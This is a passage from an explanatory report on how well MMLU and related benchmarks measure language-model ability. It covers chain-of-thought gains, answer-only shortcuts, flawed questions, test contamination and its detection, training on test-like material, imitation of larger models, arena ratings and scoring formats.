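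*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Up to 95 percent of the improvement from chain-of-thought prompting on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. An exception reported elsewhere is Moral Scenarios, an MMLU subject with 895 questions. Each requires making two separate judgments and combining the results, so writing the judgments down helps.

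The contrast with MMLU-Pro points the same way. To build that test, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, removed the MMLU questions that most of eight small models could answer. This took out 57 percent of the history questions but only 16 percent of the mathematics questions. They then added problems from science and mathematics sources, along with extra wrong options. These are the scores of five models on both tests:

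| Model | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, with reasoning | MMLU-Pro, direct answer | MMLU-Pro, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Phi-3 medium | 78.0% | 79.4% | 47.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 66.0% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 33.7% |

Reasoning eliminated 12 percent of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU and 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, so having less room to improve on MMLU doesn't fully explain its smaller gain there. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B lost almost four points on MMLU when they used reasoning. Both are base models, which may make more mistakes when they write out an explanation, though they still gained on MMLU-Pro.

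Some later models benefit more from reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini gained 7.3 points in Hanna and Feng's tests. STEM made up a third of their questions instead of the usual 22 percent, but even if the whole gain came from STEM, it would amount to about five points on the full exam. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on MMLU and two other exams. Reasoning improved scores by a statistically significant amount in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and exam.

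Models can evidently answer most MMLU questions without writing out any steps. This is consistent with MMLU mostly testing recall but doesn't prove it, because a model can do some reasoning before it produces its first word. Similarly, an economist would answer the question about the bakery's loan at once while still applying an understanding of inflation to a new case.

### Answering without seeing the question

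The four options in the bakery question mention a bank, a bakery, a loan, a fixed interest rate and money that buys less. Someone who knows economics could guess from these options alone that the question is about who gains from inflation, and then answer it.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of the three exams, and all 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC, the school science exam. High scores without the question are also common on other multiple-choice tests. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51 percent on MMMU Pro, which has ten options per question, from a model that saw neither the question nor its image.

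A high score from a model that sees only the answer options can seem to prove that a test is broken, because the model might be using superficial clues. On one ARC question about demonstrating a reaction that releases heat, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because the other options were all things found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, picking the odd one out no longer worked.

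Models shown only the answer options often used relevant knowledge to choose. They ruled out false statements, noticed what the options had in common or worked out the missing question. When a model guessed the question behind a set of MMLU options, its guess matched the real question in meaning 77 percent of the time if it then chose correctly, and 13 percent if it chose wrongly. These results come from the models' written reasoning, which may not show how they chose, and some models may have remembered the questions from training.

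*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition of a shortcut, counting a question only if models could answer it from the options alone and failed to work out what the question was. About 12 percent of the MMLU questions sampled met both conditions.

Models don't have to use a shortcut when they can also see the question. If they relied heavily on shortcuts, they should do better on questions that contain them. Yet ten models averaged 76 percent on the MMLU questions with shortcuts and 80 percent on the rest. Shortcuts are a defect in the exam, but these results don't suggest that they inflate the scores much.

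### Badly written questions

BenchMarker also has language models check questions against 19 rules that educators use when they write exams. For example, the wrong options should be plausible, and every option should fit the question grammatically. On average, an MMLU question broke 12 percent of the rules, or about two of the 19. The average was 42 percent for HellaSwag, a test of common sense with machine-written options.

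These figures are not comparable with MMLU-Redux's 6.49 percent, because a question can break a style rule and still have one clear, correct answer. The best single judge also agreed with human reviewers only 82 percent of the time, and a judge that never reported a flaw would have agreed 74 percent of the time.

Models scored 77 percent on the MMLU questions that broke at least two rules and 83 percent on the others. The bad writing may have confused the models, or those questions may have been on harder topics. Balepur and colleagues removed such questions from all 12 tests they studied, and some of the ten models moved up or down the ranking by as many as two places. Removing the same number of questions at random changed the ranking less.

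MMLU-Pro fixed some of MMLU's problems and introduced others. GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of its extra answer options, and experts reviewed them. According to BenchMarker's judges, the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7 to 17 percent, and the share with "wrong" options that were actually correct rose from 10 to 22 percent. For example, in a question about how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the keyed answer is "zero", but "does not change" counts as wrong. Some of the drop in scores from MMLU to MMLU-Pro may therefore come from faulty questions.

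### From exam questions to broader abilities

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 tests of language models published at leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the papers presented evidence that their test was valid in this sense, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

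The reviewers use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, to illustrate the problem. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but say its designers should explain more clearly how such questions relate to logical reasoning in general. Likewise, a high MMLU score is good evidence that a model can answer similar exam questions, but each broader claim needs its own evidence.

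A claim about academic knowledge in general requires a representative selection of topics. MMLU relies on free online sources, a form of convenience sampling that Bean and colleagues found in at least 27 percent of the tests they reviewed. As a result, professional law, moral scenarios, miscellaneous facts and two psychology subjects make up 31 percent of MMLU's questions, while college physics makes up 0.7 percent. The law and accounting questions are based on American rules, so a high score on them is little evidence that a model knows French law.

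Exams for people can also omit what models find difficult. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

A tester could support a claim about reasoning by using new problems that are unlikely to be in a model's training data, and varying the number of steps while keeping the necessary facts the same. If accuracy fell sharply as the steps increased, the difficulty would lie in the reasoning. MMLU was not designed for this comparison, which is one reason Paquin and Jain had to estimate reasoning depth from the wording.

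Claims about how well a model does practical work need evidence from that work, but fewer than 10 percent of the tests in the review used complete real-world tasks. A law firm that wants a model to review contracts could have its lawyers mark up a few hundred old contracts and check whether the model finds the same problems. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) also recommends that social scientists start with small, open models and build a limited test for the task at hand, covering the whole procedure from the prompt to the final measurement.

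## Test questions and test-like material in training data

Since MMLU's questions came from public websites and anyone can download the exam, the answers may already be in a model's training data.

Training data can raise a score in three ways. First, if a training document contains the exact question about the bakery's loan followed by "Answer: B", training makes B more probable after that text, even if the model doesn't connect the answer with inflation.

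A paraphrase might replace the bakery with a butcher or translate the question into French. Training on it strengthens the same link between problem and answer, which can help the model answer the original too. Paraphrases are hard to distinguish clearly from ordinary study material. A textbook passage on inflation and fixed-rate loans also reveals the answer, and a good exam should reward learning from textbooks.

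Training data can also include thousands of other four-option questions. These don't teach the facts a test question requires, such as who gains from inflation, but they train the model to compare four options and reply with a letter. Training on them breaks no rule, and it can change scores as much as contamination, which is researchers' term for copies and close paraphrases of test questions in the training data.

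### Searching for copies

Developers usually look for copies of test questions in training data by matching word sequences. A program takes every run of, say, 13 words in a test question and checks whether it also occurs in the training documents. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which sorted test questions into "clean" and "dirty". Meta estimated that contamination might have raised Llama 3's scores by up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of common sense, while OpenAI concluded that it had very little effect on GPT-4's results.

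Word matching misses paraphrases and translations. Test material can also enter training data through datasets derived from a benchmark, according to *BAITBENCH* (2026). Word matching also flags some text that did not come from a test, such as a legal website's quotation of a statute that an exam question also quotes.

Some developers therefore also check for similar meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. That is about 5 million pairs, which is manageable, but checking trillions of words of training text as carefully would take far more work.

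Outsiders rarely have the training data, but they can search the web for copies of test questions. Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5 check Google results for exact or nearly exact matches, and it found copies of 45 percent of the MMLU questions they sampled. Many exam questions appear on flashcard and tutoring sites. Ten models averaged 85 percent on the MMLU questions with copies online and 75 percent on the rest.

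If memorisation caused that whole gap, it would add about 4.5 points to the total score. But questions that many students use for revision may also be easier. On some other exams in the study, including AQuA and the SAT, models did slightly worse on the questions with copies online. Removing such questions from all 12 tests did not change the ranking of the ten models.

The web search results matched those of human checkers on 71 percent of a validation sample. Most of the mismatches were copies that people could find but the search missed. A copy on the web may also be absent from a particular model's training data.

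### Looking for signs of memory

Other methods test the model directly. One is to hide a wrong option and ask the model to fill it in. The bakery question's option C, "Both, because the loan is worth more at the end of the year", would be hard to guess word for word, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen it. The method works badly when the hidden option is predictable, as when the other three are 2, 4 and 8.

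In *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave 40 models the text of 1,000 questions without any of the answer options and checked whether the models produced the original choices. About a tenth of the models reproduced between 1 and 5 percent of MMLU's choices, and the others reproduced less than 1 percent.

A model can reproduce a question's answer options exactly without having seen the question in training. In the paper's example, which asks which disease doctors treat with a certain enzyme, a model produced all four original options: Fabry disease, Gaucher disease, Hurler syndrome and Pompe disease. These are all inherited disorders that doctors treat by replacing an enzyme, and they are in alphabetical order, so someone who knew the subject might write the same list. The check can also miss a question that was in the training data, because a model may recognise the right answer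 without being able to recite the wrong ones.

A tester can also reword a question or shuffle its options and see whether accuracy falls. A model that has memorised the text or the answer's letter should do worse, but so may one that has never seen the question, since Hanna and Feng found that many models change their answers when the options are reordered. The tester needs to make the same changes to new questions for comparison. This method also misses memorisation that carries over to a reworded question. A model that learned the bakery answer from a copy may still recognise the problem when it involves a butcher.

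### A new exam in MMLU's style

Zhao and colleagues at Microsoft built a test called MMLU-CF (for "contamination-free"). They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 200 billion web documents and discarded those that were badly formatted, duplicated or not in English. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of the rest from 0 to 9, and the researchers drew 50,000 questions centred on level 6. Nearly a third of MMLU's questions were below level 4. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude then checked the 50,000 questions for quality and harmful content, and 20,000 remained.

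These questions had been on public websites, so the researchers altered them in three steps:

1. GPT-4o reworded the question.
2. A program shuffled the options.
3. Half of the time, the program replaced one option with "None of the other choices". If it replaced the correct option, the new one became correct.

The researchers published 10,000 questions for validation and kept the other 10,000 secret for the test. Developers can submit a model for the researchers to run. If models later score much higher on the published half, that will be a sign of contamination. The secret questions are less secure when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because testing it means sending the questions there.

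All 50 models scored lower on MMLU-CF than on MMLU. These are some of the results:

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF | Rank on MMLU | Rank on MMLU-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 92.3% | 80.3% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 73.4% | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.3% | 68.8% | 7 | 11 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.3% | 63.7% | 13 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.2% | 63.9% | 25 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.3% | 53.7% | 29 | 36 |
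| Phi-3.5-mini | 69.1% | 57.9% | 33 | 29 |

Zhao and colleagues write that the rankings changed considerably, but the largest move was seven places, and the top five models kept their order. Across all 50 models, the two sets of ranks correlate at about 0.98. Some of the movement also comes from the MMLU column, because it mixes test procedures. Llama 3.1 70B's score comes from a test with written reasoning and no examples, and several Qwen2.5 scores come from MMLU-Redux.

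### Memorisation or harder questions

GPT-4o lost 14.6 points between the two exams. The researchers also applied their changes to MMLU itself, which makes it possible to divide up the loss:

| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, unchanged | 88.0% | 71.4% | 68.1% |
| MMLU, reworded and shuffled | 85.0% | 67.3% | 65.2% |
| MMLU, all three changes | 79.8% | 62.1% | 59.1% |
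| MMLU-CF, before the changes | 79.8% | 65.3% | 63.8% |
| MMLU-CF, reworded and shuffled | 77.9% | 62.8% | 61.8% |
| MMLU-CF, all three changes | 73.4% | 58.2% | 57.1% |

GPT-4o scored 8.2 points lower on the new questions before anyone altered them. Rewording and shuffling lowered its score by another 1.9 points, and using "None of the other choices" as an answer option lowered it by 4.5. The researchers say that this last change makes questions harder, so the 4.5-point drop is not evidence of memorisation.

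Rewording and shuffling are more informative. They lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.0 points on MMLU and 1.9 on the new questions, a difference of 1.1 points. The difference was 1.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.9 for Llama. Memory of MMLU's exact wording and option order therefore seems to add only a point or two to these models' scores. The effect could be larger if they had also seen the new questions in their original form.

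The 8.2 points are harder to interpret because the researchers deliberately chose harder questions, and GPT-4o may also have remembered the content of some MMLU questions. Giving both exams to people who had seen neither would show how much harder the new one is.

Zhao and colleagues also conclude that smaller models are more susceptible to contamination, since the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama fell more than GPT-4o's when all three changes were applied. But rewording and shuffling lowered Llama's score slightly less than GPT-4o's. Llama's larger total drop came from the third change, the "None of the other choices" option, which a weaker model would struggle with even without contamination.

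### Adding test questions on purpose

The cleanest way to measure contamination is to cause it. Bordt and colleagues trained models from scratch on web text mixed with questions from seven multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. They repeated some questions 4, 12 or 144 times and left 10,000 others out. All the models in this table had about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that researchers call "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model that made it popular:

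| Parameters | Unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the test questions in the training text raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the largest model's by almost 16. The difference was larger when every model had the same 7 billion tokens of training text, with gains of 5 and 20 points. A single copy of 10,000 questions makes up only about 0.003 percent of the 774-million-parameter model's training text, but the researchers estimate that it could raise the score on those questions by as much as 3 points.

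Later training on new text can undo the gain. In another experiment, the smallest model was trained on the questions early and then on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of fresh text. By the end, it did no better on questions that had appeared 144 times than on questions that had never appeared. When the later training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, some of the advantage remained. Copies of the questions spread evenly through training had the strongest effect.

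The researchers then added four copies of four tests, not including MMLU, partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its scores rose by 17 points on average. After 13 percent of the remaining training, the gain had shrunk to about 2 points. Many current models are trained on far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio, so a copy of MMLU that appears early in training may have little effect on the finished model.

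The effect may not disappear completely. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and still found a statistically significant gain from 144 copies after the same amount of further training. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built to study memorisation, showed gains on three tests from a single copy. The gains mostly didn't extend to unseen questions from the same tests, and some depended on format. When models had trained on multiple-choice versions of the questions but were tested on fill-in versions, more copies could lower accuracy.

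A test that requires full written solutions seems to have to appear more times in the training data than a multiple-choice test before scores rise much. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Ten or fewer copies barely raised scores, while about 100 brought them close to the maximum. A model needs only a slight preference for the right option to answer a four-option question correctly, but it can make a mistake at any word of a written solution.

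The models had learned the text of the problems, not the mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero, however many copies of the originals were in the training data. Making the models choose words more randomly also removed most of the benefit. Here too, fresh training text weakened the effect.

Contamination near the end of training is more worrying, because little fresh text follows it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 7B averaged 53.3 percent on six tests after further training on three copies of them and 10,000 ordinary examples. A version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples averaged 42.5 percent.

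Developers could correct their own scores by planting test questions in the training data. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes adding some test questions a known number of times, measuring how much the model gains on them, and using this to estimate the gain from accidental copies. The paper tries this on Hubble models with 8 billion parameters, using an otherwise identical model trained without the planted questions to get the true score. An outsider can't apply the correction to a finished model, because the questions have to be planted during training.

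### Training on the test task

Training a model on the same kind of question as a test leaves no copied test questions to find in the training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test when training a model. Some developers mix questions and answers into the first stage of training, and others choose the mixture of training documents that gives better test scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct version, in which a program scores web documents by their similarity to test questions and keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the text.

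Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Around late 2023, developers began to describe such practices in their reports, so the researchers divided the models at November 2023. They then fitted this formula to the scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, the school mathematics test:

> accuracy = guessing rate + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is the amount of computation used in training, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The constant c marks the point where models start to do better than guessing, and α measures how fast accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same amount of computation. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

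The researchers then trained every model on the same test-like examples before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and some rose more than ten points from the guessing rate. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

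As a check, the study recreated the original gap by giving only some of the older models one round of practice. Those models then led the others by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Giving all the models further practice removed this lead too.

The gap could still have come from copies of MMLU in the newer models' training data. To test this, the researchers used ARC and HellaSwag, which normally use answer-text scoring without listing the options in the prompt. They rewrote both in MMLU's format, with four lettered options, and also ran MMLU the other way round:

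| Test | Gap with options unlisted | Gap with lettered options | Gap with lettered options after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | about 7 points | 0.5 points |

The newer models led only when they had to choose a letter. If they had memorised MMLU's questions or simply knew more, they should also have led when MMLU's answer options weren't listed. Most of their advantage therefore seems to have come from skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

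Equal practice also changed comparisons between model families. Qwen 1.5 clearly outscored Llama 2 and Pythia at the same level of computation before the practice, but none of the three was clearly ahead afterwards. The rise since November 2023 in the best scores at each level of computation shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

A non-significant difference after the adjustment doesn't prove that the models are equal, and 600,000 mathematics examples may teach older models things that newer ones learned in some other way. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how much of the progress since then comes from training on test-like material.

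### Rankings after equal practice

If unequal practice distorts scores, giving models equal practice should make their rankings more similar across tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) checked this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 24 tests and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on each test's practice questions, making 1,464 tuned models, and then ranked the models on every test. MMLU was not among the tests.

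Kendall's τ measures agreement between two tests as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On average, it rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 after. Ignoring ties, two tests agreed on the order of about 76 percent of model pairs before practice and 88 percent after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. Between the two mathematics tests, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

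After practice, a single factor accounted for 86 percent of the variation in scores, up from 70 percent, and this factor rose with the amount of computation used in training. As with MMLU's subjects, differences in model size could produce such a factor even if the tests measured different abilities. But the range of sizes was the same before practice, so it can't explain why agreement between the tests improved.

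For base models, Zhang and colleagues could predict the rankings after practice fairly well from how accurately each model had predicted ordinary text beforehand. The final order therefore seems to reflect existing differences between the models. The prediction worked much less well for instruction-tuned models.

The method is expensive. Many newer tests have no practice questions, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to tune their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need practice questions. This made the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, more similar.

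### Whether practice is an unfair advantage

Training on test-like material can also teach a model something useful. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider it cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes adopted it.

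The case for practice is strongest when the test resembles what people want from a model. Someone who needs help with mathematics benefits if the model has worked through many problems and can apply that skill to new ones. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, 1.2 million ordinary practice examples raised the score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 22 to 60 percent, while a small practice set plus copies of the competition's own problems raised it only to 40 percent.

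Training on test-like material is harder to justify for MMLU, because few people need a chatbot to choose among four lettered options. Practice in that format can raise a model's score without teaching it any more law or medicine. The newer models' lead disappeared when the options were removed from the prompt, so that lead doesn't show that they knew more.

Which score is more useful also depends on whether the model will be trained further. A company that will use a model unchanged needs to know its present performance, including any gains from practice. If the company plans to train the model on its own documents, the score after equal practice is more useful, because that training may erase the advantage another model got from earlier practice. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both scores.

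## Comparing small and large models

A small model can match a large model's MMLU score by training on questions like those on the test, or match its share of arena votes by learning to imitate the large model's writing, without becoming as capable.

### Copying a larger model's style

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. One was Vicuna, the winner of the first arena ranking, whose makers claimed it had 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained their own imitation models to check such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

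About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70 percent of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. This figure includes ties, so a model that tied 70 percent of the time and lost every other comparison would get the same result.

On MMLU, a coding test and Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, the imitators did no better than the models they started from. On Natural Questions they did worse, unless their training consisted of similar questions:

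| Further training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| General conversations with ChatGPT | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31 percent. About 6,000 examples of the right kind cut the larger model's gap with ChatGPT from 11 points to 4, while the general conversations widened it to 16. A small model can come close to a large one on a single skill without catching up on others.

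The imitators learned mostly style from the general conversations. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13 percent of the time before the training and 81 percent after it. When ChatGPT was given the same prompt again, its second answer was also a list 83 percent of the time. One imitator was asked to explain how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Its answer was completely wrong, although it had an overview, a tidy list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT's.

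The researchers had removed coding requests from the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably, so the votes didn't cover coding, one of the skills that imitation had failed to improve. Answer format probably explains part of the fall on Natural Questions, because the test counts only exact matches and a model that has learned to chat may put the right name inside a sentence. But format doesn't easily explain why the MMLU scores failed to rise.

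The crowd workers did like the imitators more as the underlying model grew, but adding more ChatGPT conversations soon stopped helping. The imitation data was also at least a thousand times smaller than the data for the models' original training. The experiment is a warning about what votes can miss, but it is poor evidence of how good today's small models are, because developers now put far more work into them.

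### Easy and hard requests

A year later, Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B rose to the top of the arena's English leaderboard, alongside the best closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) examined its battles with five of those models. Llama 3 won on creative and other open-ended writing but lost on mathematics and coding, and its win rate fell significantly as requests got harder. Removing repeated requests and unusual voters made little difference to its win rate. Llama 3's answers were friendlier and more conversational than its rivals', and these traits were more common in the battles it won. The much smaller Llama 3 8B also dropped in the ranking when LMSYS kept only hard requests.

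An overall rating can hide this pattern, because it averages over whatever people ask. In LMArena's 2025 data, 37 percent of requests were hard. Suppose a small model wins only 35 percent of its battles with a large one on those requests. On the easy ones both models give good answers, so style decides many of the votes:

| Small model's style | Wins on easy requests | Wins on hard requests | Wins overall | Overall rating gap |
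|---|---|---|---|---|
| As popular as the large model's | 50% | 35% | 44% | 39 points behind |
| More popular | 60% | 35% | 51% | 5 points ahead |

On hard requests alone, the small model trails by 108 points in both cases. A user could reasonably choose it for help with a wedding speech, but the rating for hard or coding requests is more useful for choosing a model to debug a program. The gaps between models in LMArena's 2025 ratings also widened as requests got harder.

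Interconnects considers the arena's harder categories only slightly better than the overall score for comparing top models, because judging such models takes experts in each subject. A voter who can't solve a hard problem may still pick the friendlier answer.

The French arena, Compar:IA, has a mode that deliberately pairs a large model with a small one. According to Zilinskas and colleagues, it supplied 8 percent of their decisive votes, or about 11,000. They also show how adjusting for formatting moves individual models. These are some of the largest changes among 116 models:

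| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 3 | 24 |
| Mistral Small (March 2026) | 9 | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 | 45 | 27 |
| o4-mini | 76 | 63 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 78 | 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80 | 102 |

Formatting seems to depend more on the developer than on model size. When rankings were adjusted for formatting, Mistral's large and small models fell by almost the same number of places, and o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, rose. If heavy formatting were mainly a way for small models to keep up, the small models should have fallen and the large ones risen. The usual adjustment therefore can't replace checking how a small model does on hard requests.

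### The floor and the ceiling of MMLU

On MMLU, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25 percent. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its score p is then

> p = k + 0.25 × (1 − k)

and rearranging gives the score corrected for guessing:

> k = (p − 0.25) / 0.75

| MMLU score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0% |
| 43.9% (largest GPT-3, 2020) | 25% |
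| 60% | 47% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 87% |

The correction for guessing never changes the order of models on the same exam, and it widens the margins of error by the same factor as the gaps between scores. It matters when people compare scores by their ratio. For example, scores of 80 and 40 percent become 73 and 20 percent after correction, so the higher score goes from twice the lower one to more than three times.

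The formula assumes that a model either answers a question reliably or guesses at random among all the options. A model that always ruled out two wrong options and guessed between the other two would score 50 percent. The formula would estimate that it answered a third of the questions without guessing, although it guessed on every one.

When two models score near chance on MMLU, equal scores are weak evidence that the models are equally good. A model that guesses on all 14,042 questions will usually score between 24.3 and 25.7 percent. This is why MMLU couldn't distinguish the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 from the 13-billion-parameter version.

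The strongest models have similar MMLU scores, and the exam's faulty questions make the small gaps between them look less important than they are. Suppose a small model scores 88 percent and a large one 92, and each loses 4 points to faulty questions. The small model's score is 96 percent of the large one's, but it loses twice as many points on the sound questions, 8 compared with 4.

Item response theory gives a more exact account of why easy questions separate strong models poorly. In the two-parameter version, the information that a question provides about a model's ability is

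> information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. With a chance of 50 percent, P × (1 − P) is 0.25. With a chance of 95 percent it is 0.0475, so the question provides about a fifth as much information.

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this formula to pick out the most informative items in sets of coding, mathematics and general knowledge tasks, which combined benchmark questions with arena requests. For 18 recent models, the top tenth of the items gave nearly the same ranking as the full set, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 in each area. Most of *DualEval*'s benchmark questions are much harder than MMLU's. Among models that score around 90 percent on MMLU, an even smaller share of the questions probably provides most of the information that distinguishes them.

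But the best tenth of the questions depends on the models being compared. Questions that separate two leading models may be far too hard for a model with 1 billion parameters, while those that separate two tiny models are trivial for the leaders. An exam for comparing small and large models needs questions across the whole range of difficulty.

### Scoring format and model size

A small model that scores near chance may have learned more than its score reflects. Letter scoring requires the model to identify the right answer among four options, match it to its letter and make that letter the most probable next word. Many small base models fail at the last steps and favour one letter. The same can happen to a large model early in its training. Answer-text scoring is less demanding, especially if the prompt leaves out the options, because base models are trained to continue text.

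Hugging Face's 2023 comparison of testing programs shows how much this can matter. The figures in brackets are corrected for guessing:

| Model | Letter scoring | Scoring on the letter and full wording |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% (51%) | 48.8% (32%) |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% (1%) | 35.0% (13%) |
| Gap | 38.2 points | 13.8 points |

Falcon 7B scores about as well as guessing on MMLU when it has to answer by letter. Scoring the text of each option instead gives a result that guessing could not plausibly produce, so the model has learned some of the material. LLaMA 65B can answer by letter, and it scores lower on option text because the length and phrasing of each option affect the result.

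*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a testing standard from the Allen Institute for AI, addresses this problem by having testers run each model in both formats and keep the higher score. This is fairer for comparing what the models know, but the small and large models' scores may then come from different tasks. For a company whose software needs a reliable A, B, C or D, the score from the letter format is more useful.

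The multiple-choice format can also make progress look sudden. As model size or training time increases, scores on letter answers may stay near 25 percent, the guessing rate, and then rise sharply. Part of that jump can come from models learning to answer with letters, while their knowledge grows gradually. Training on the test task has a similar effect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that it lifted some older models more than ten points above the guessing rate.

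### The smallest model above 60 percent

According to Stanford HAI's 2025 *AI Index Report*, the smallest model to score above 60 percent on MMLU in 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had passed the same mark with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction.

The division is correct, and both models passed 60 percent, but a smaller model than PaLM also did so in 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.5 percent in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which came out a week before the PaLM paper. Measured from Chinchilla, the reduction in size is 18-fold.

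Size is also only part of what a model costs to make. Multiplying parameters by training tokens gives a rough comparison of the computation that went into each model:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU score | Training computation (Phi-3-mini = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 69% | 34 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 68% | 8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 69% | 1 |

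Phi-3-mini had more than four times as much training text as PaLM. Using more text was part of how its developers kept the model small, which makes sense for a model that has to run on a phone. It still needed only an eighth of Chinchilla's computation to reach the same score. Microsoft attributes much of this gain in efficiency to the training data, a mixture of carefully filtered web pages and text written by other language models.

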